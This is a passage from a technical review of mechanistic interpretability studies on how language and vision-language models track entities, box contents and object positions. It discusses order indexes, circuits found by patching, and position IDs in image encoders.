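Dai and colleagues tested whether the relation index is simply an attribute's place in the description of its entity. They left the first entity's facts alone, but deleted some of the facts about the other two entities in one version and shuffled them in another. Each fact kept the relation index set by the first entity. A map fitted to the altered texts predicted the indexes in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and a map fitted to the original texts did about equally well on the altered ones.

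They also wrote texts in 13 patterns where entities have different sets of relations. In one, Lee was born in Split and lives in Hamilton, while Rick is fond of Perm and dislikes Houston. Perm is the first city mentioned for Rick, but its relation is the third to appear in the text. Maps fitted to these patterns reached an R² of about 0.95, so the vectors contain more than an attribute's place in its own sentence.

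The entity index doesn't simply count clauses either. In another set of texts, the first clause is about a window, the next two are about a glass and a keyboard, and the fourth returns to the window. The two indexes remained easy to read, and maps fitted to the ordinary texts still worked. This result can be reconciled with Zhou's finding that the index counts facts and not names if the model numbers each new subject, counting "Alice and Bob" as one subject and keeping the window's number when it returns.

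The relation axis has a more serious problem. In the examples that the paper prints, every text in a domain introduces the relations in the same order, with birthplace always first and the disliked city always last. "Third relation" and "city that someone loves" therefore always refer to the same relation, and a regression can't show which one the model encodes. Shuffling the later entities doesn't help, because the first entity always sets the same order. Texts that introduce the relations in varying orders would show which one it is. The entity axis doesn't have this problem, since the names change from text to text.

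Dai and colleagues found direct evidence that meaning affects the relation axis. They wrote texts in which some of the four relations have similar meanings. In one version, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In other versions, the first relation differs from the last three, or the last differs from the first three. Attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates on the axis, whereas a pure order code would space the four attributes the same way in every version.

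The grid also changes between domains. A map fitted to one domain often predicted the indexes poorly in another. The researchers corrected for this by adding a shift to each vector before applying the map, and the predictions improved. But their formula computes a separate shift for every cell:

Δ(e, r) = average h for cell (e, r) in the first domain − average h for cell (e, r) in the second

This moves the average of each cell exactly onto the average of its counterpart, so even two unrelated arrangements would line up. It also requires knowing an attribute's cell in advance. In some cases the shift alone predicted the indexes better than the attribute's own vector did, and the researchers acknowledge that the shift may contain information about the indexes. A single shift for all twelve cells would test more fairly whether the grids have the same shape.

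The evidence for an order code is therefore stronger for entities than for relations. It also comes from generated text. When the researchers tried their method on real documents, they could identify the grid in texts that resembled the ones they had fitted it to.

### Adding an object

Facts can also change within a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list the contents of seven boxes and then add instructions, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 or moving an apple from one box to another. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

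A model could keep an up-to-date record of every box as it reads. To look for such a record, the researchers trained two kinds of linear probes on the prompt's last token. The first kind predicted which box, if any, holds a given object, and the second only whether the object is in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind was right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The second kind was right almost 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The last token therefore contains the state of the queried box but not a full record. Probing the period after the last instruction gave no better results.

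The queried box's earlier and final contents became readable in about the same layers. If the model still worked through the changes to the box one at a time, from layer to layer, the earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question. Probes can miss a record that is spread over many tokens, so the probe results are better evidence of what the last token contains than that the model keeps no record.

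If Box 1 holds a peach from the start and the text later adds a watch, the model has to find two objects for one box. The researchers used path patching to find the circuit of heads that retrieves each object. Both circuits have the same four groups of heads as the circuit for boxes whose contents don't change. The two circuits share a fair number of the heads that work at the last token, but few of the heads that work at the box labels. Early heads at the labels read the clause in which a box receives its object, and although the circuits share few of them, they do much the same job in both. When the researchers transferred activations from one circuit to the other, one group at a time, transferring those of the early heads gave the highest accuracy.

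The two circuits also use the same order subspace. To create the counterfactual prompt, the researchers shuffled the clauses of the initial description, separately shuffled the instructions to add objects, and named new objects. They patched the last token and trained a mask to select the few directions that encode the original object's place in the order, then did the same for the added object. Each mask worked about as well for the other object as for its own. Different heads therefore write the order index in a format that the later heads can read in both cases. The patches worked better for added objects, which come late in the text, as expected if the model represents order most sharply at the ends of a list.

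It is still unclear how the model numbers an added object. With seven boxes in the description, the first added object could count as the eighth item or as the first of a new series. The two prompts have the same number of clauses of each kind, so both schemes predict the same answers.

### Removing an object

Removal seems to work without an order index. The model marks the word "jar" in the instruction with what Tang, Zhao and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes the word a less likely answer whichever box the question is about. Probes could detect the jar's removal from Box 2 at both "jar" and the box label. Erasing this information at the label didn't bring the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing it at "jar" did.

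This shortcut works in the original task because no object is ever in two boxes. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations where it should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
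| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, but only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third. In the third situation, the model has to determine which instruction came last, and the tag doesn't contain that information. Llama-3.1-70B almost always gets this case right, so it must have some way to take the order of the instructions into account, but the study doesn't identify it.

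When an object moves, the model combines the two operations by adding a remove tag to the object and a tag at the new box to mark the object as present there.

### Swapping two boxes

A swap changes the pairs without adding or removing anything. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg use prompts where Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then swap the items in Boxes R and S and ask what is in Box R.

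The model could rewrite the pairs as soon as it reads the swap. Or it could leave them as they are and redirect the search when the question comes. In the second case, it looks up the number k of the box in the question and changes it if the swap involved boxes i and j:

ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise

It then returns the object whose number is ρ(k). For Box R, the first box, the new number is 2, so it returns the sock.

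Oh and Demberg found support for redirection in Gemma-2-9B. They patched tokens between 300 pairs of prompts to trace how information reached the answer. Information about the sock came straight from its original mention, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. Patching the period after the swap mainly affected the answer for one box, while patching the final colon had a stronger effect and worked for all three. If the model had rewritten every pair at the swap, the period should have carried the changes for all the boxes.

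They then looked for the heads involved, using the groups in the static circuit as a guide, and described five roles: marking the pairs, passing on the swap, updating the place, pointing to the new place and retrieving the object. The circuits are small but keep most of the model's accuracy. Guessing among the three objects would give 33%.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads |
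|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

In Gemma-2-9B, none of the heads that mark the pairs contributed enough to stay in the circuit. The information they would supply may already be in the residual stream, or other heads may supply it.

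To identify the heads that point to the new place, Oh and Demberg copied attention patterns at the final colon from a counterfactual prompt into the original. One counterfactual kept the boxes in order but replaced the sock with an egg. The other swapped Boxes R and S, so the answer was the first object instead of the second. In Gemma-2-9B, copying the pointing heads' patterns from the swapped-box prompt raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original, by 6.79. Copying them from the egg prompt raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a place and don't carry the object. But an attention pattern is a set of weights on particular tokens, and the prompts share a template, so this test can't separate the order index from the token position.

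The pointing heads had the same function in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not clearly in Llama-3.2-3B. In all three models, patching the retrieving heads raised the logit of "egg" and lowered that of "rabbit", which suggests that these heads supply the object. This result is puzzling because copied attention weights can only change where a head attends within the original prompt, which doesn't contain "egg".

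The Gemma and Llama families differ more clearly in how they responded to edits of queries and keys. The responses were consistent with number matching in the Gemma models but not in the Llama models. All four models may leave the original pairs in place, but there is much less evidence that the Llama models compare a new number with the old ones.

### Position codes in images

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns patches of an image into vectors called image tokens. A language model, the backbone, processes these tokens together with the text. Objects in an image have no order of mention, so an index for them has to come from the layout.

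Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, studied seven such models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. An image might show a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle. The prompt lists the square and the circle, and the model has to name the triangle. The researchers found three sets of heads, which pass along an index they call a position ID:

- ID retrieval heads work at the words that describe an object and fetch the object's position ID from the image.
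- ID selection heads work at the last token and select the position ID of the object that the prompt hasn't mentioned.
- Feature retrieval heads use this ID to find the object's image tokens and fetch its color and shape.

In Qwen2-VL, the three sets are mostly in layers 12 to 16, 18 to 19 and 20 to 27. Assouel and colleagues found the first two sets using pairs of images in which two objects swap positions while the prompt stays the same. Patching a head that carries only an object's features should not change the model's output, while patching one that carries the object's position should make the model name the object the prompt has already mentioned.

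They also edited the IDs by averaging each head's output separately over images with the relevant object on the left and images with it on the right, then subtracting one average and adding the other. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two colored animals, the edit produced the predicted answer in more than 79% of cases for every set of heads and every model. These figures come from the best settings the researchers tried.

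In another experiment, swapping two objects' IDs in the keys of the image tokens that cover them made the model report the wrong object's color. This resembles how queries match keys in text.

### Order or location

A position ID could encode a fixed location in the image or a place relative to the other objects. To test which, Assouel and colleagues arranged four shapes in a two-by-two block and put the block in different corners of a three-by-three grid. The center square always contained a shape, but its place within the block changed, from the bottom right in one corner to the top left in another. In the Qwen models, the vectors mainly reflected the place within the block. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models, perhaps because they handle positions differently or had less training data.

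*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, by Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), traces where the index comes from. The images show three objects in a row or column, and the prompt asks about the object on one side of the middle one. When the researchers patched the last token in Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer changed in the same stages as in text. Patches up to layer 19 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the model named the object in the same position as the counterfactual answer, and from layer 23 it gave the counterfactual answer.

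The encoder supplies most of this information and spreads it across many tokens. A probe trained only on the tokens of the left, middle and right objects also classified the background above and below them, so its predictions formed vertical strips. Swapping only the tokens of the left and right objects did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips did. In text, by contrast, the order index is on one token or a few neighboring ones.

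The backbone can also produce an order code. To isolate it, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the layout from the encoder's output. They replaced each colored square's tokens with those of the same square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background's tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy dropped from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected by chance. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. The backbone had apparently built an order code on those tokens, which it could do because the image tokens were still in the same sequence.

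Mistral's Pixtral-12B seems to rely on this second source. Exchanging its strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where exchanging the objects worked after the removal. The model answered only 55% of the questions about colored squares correctly, perhaps because it lacks a strong signal from the encoder.

The same study tested order against location with two rows of three squares, one shifted left and the other right so that the last square of the left row was in the same place as the first square of the right row. A probe trained on the encoder's vectors from both rows could tell whether the shared place held a first or a last square, so the encoder represents order. But a probe trained on one row did poorly on the other, with at most 10% accuracy in Gemma-3-4B and 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B, so the encoder also represents fixed location. Edits to the encoder's output produced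 both the answers predicted by order and those predicted by location, while edits to the backbone's own representations almost always produced the answers predicted by order.

The encoder therefore represents both an object's location and its order, meaning its place among the other objects from left to right or top to bottom. The backbone's own code mainly represents order and is the closer counterpart of the order index in text, but in most of these models it contributes less than the encoder's.

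A model that lists several objects also has to record how far it has got. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests what this record contains, using strips of panels that each show a shape and a letter. In one run, Qwen3-VL-8B has written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers patch its last comma into a second run, where the model must list the letters in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 but hasn't started. If the comma records the number of answers given, the model should continue with panel 3. If it records which panels are done, the model should begin with panel 1. If it records the last panel reached, the model should jump to panel 6.

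At layers 13 to 18 the model usually continued with panel 3, but at layer 20 it jumped to panel 6 in 98% of cases, so the comma contains a count of the answers at the earlier layers and a place in the image later. The place matters most for what comes next. This test can't show whether the place is a panel number or a location, because the fourth panel is in the same spot in both images.

### When objects share features

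Vision-language models often attach a color to the wrong shape, and Assouel and colleagues connect these errors to position IDs. They compared images where every object has its own color and shape with images where four objects combine two colors and two shapes. In the second kind, "red square" also partly matches the red circle and the blue square, so the ID retrieval heads can pick up several IDs that interfere with one another. The vectors did contain less accurate information about position in these images, both at the words that describe an object and at the last token.

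To test whether this causes the errors, the researchers averaged the output of the ID selection heads for each place in images with distinct objects. They then inserted these averages while the model processed images with shared features.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, IDs replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
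| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, so weak IDs cause some of the errors. But the replacement closed at most half of the gap, even though a clean ID specifies the right place to look. The averages may be too imprecise, or the later heads may also fail to distinguish objects that share features.

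In long lists of text, the order signal becomes less precise. Here, the problem occurs one step earlier, when the model uses an object's features to find its index. This step also depends on content when the input is text.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried to correct errors in ordinary photographs by strengthening the encoder's order signal. They asked whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it, and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders. Gemma-3-4B was right 53% of the time and Qwen2-VL-2B 60%. They then added the directions found by their probes to every image token. With one strength for all images, this corrected 27% of Gemma's failures and 43% of Qwen's, compared with 8% and 13% for random directions. Choosing the best strength for each image raised the figures to 40% and 55%, but that requires knowing the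 right answer.

Directions learned from left-right pairs corrected 33% of Qwen's failures on above and below, compared with 35% for directions learned from vertical pairs. This suggests that the two axes share some code for first and second. It is less clear why the method works. Taken literally, the formula adds the same vectors to every image token, so it doesn't increase the difference between tokens on the left and those on the right.
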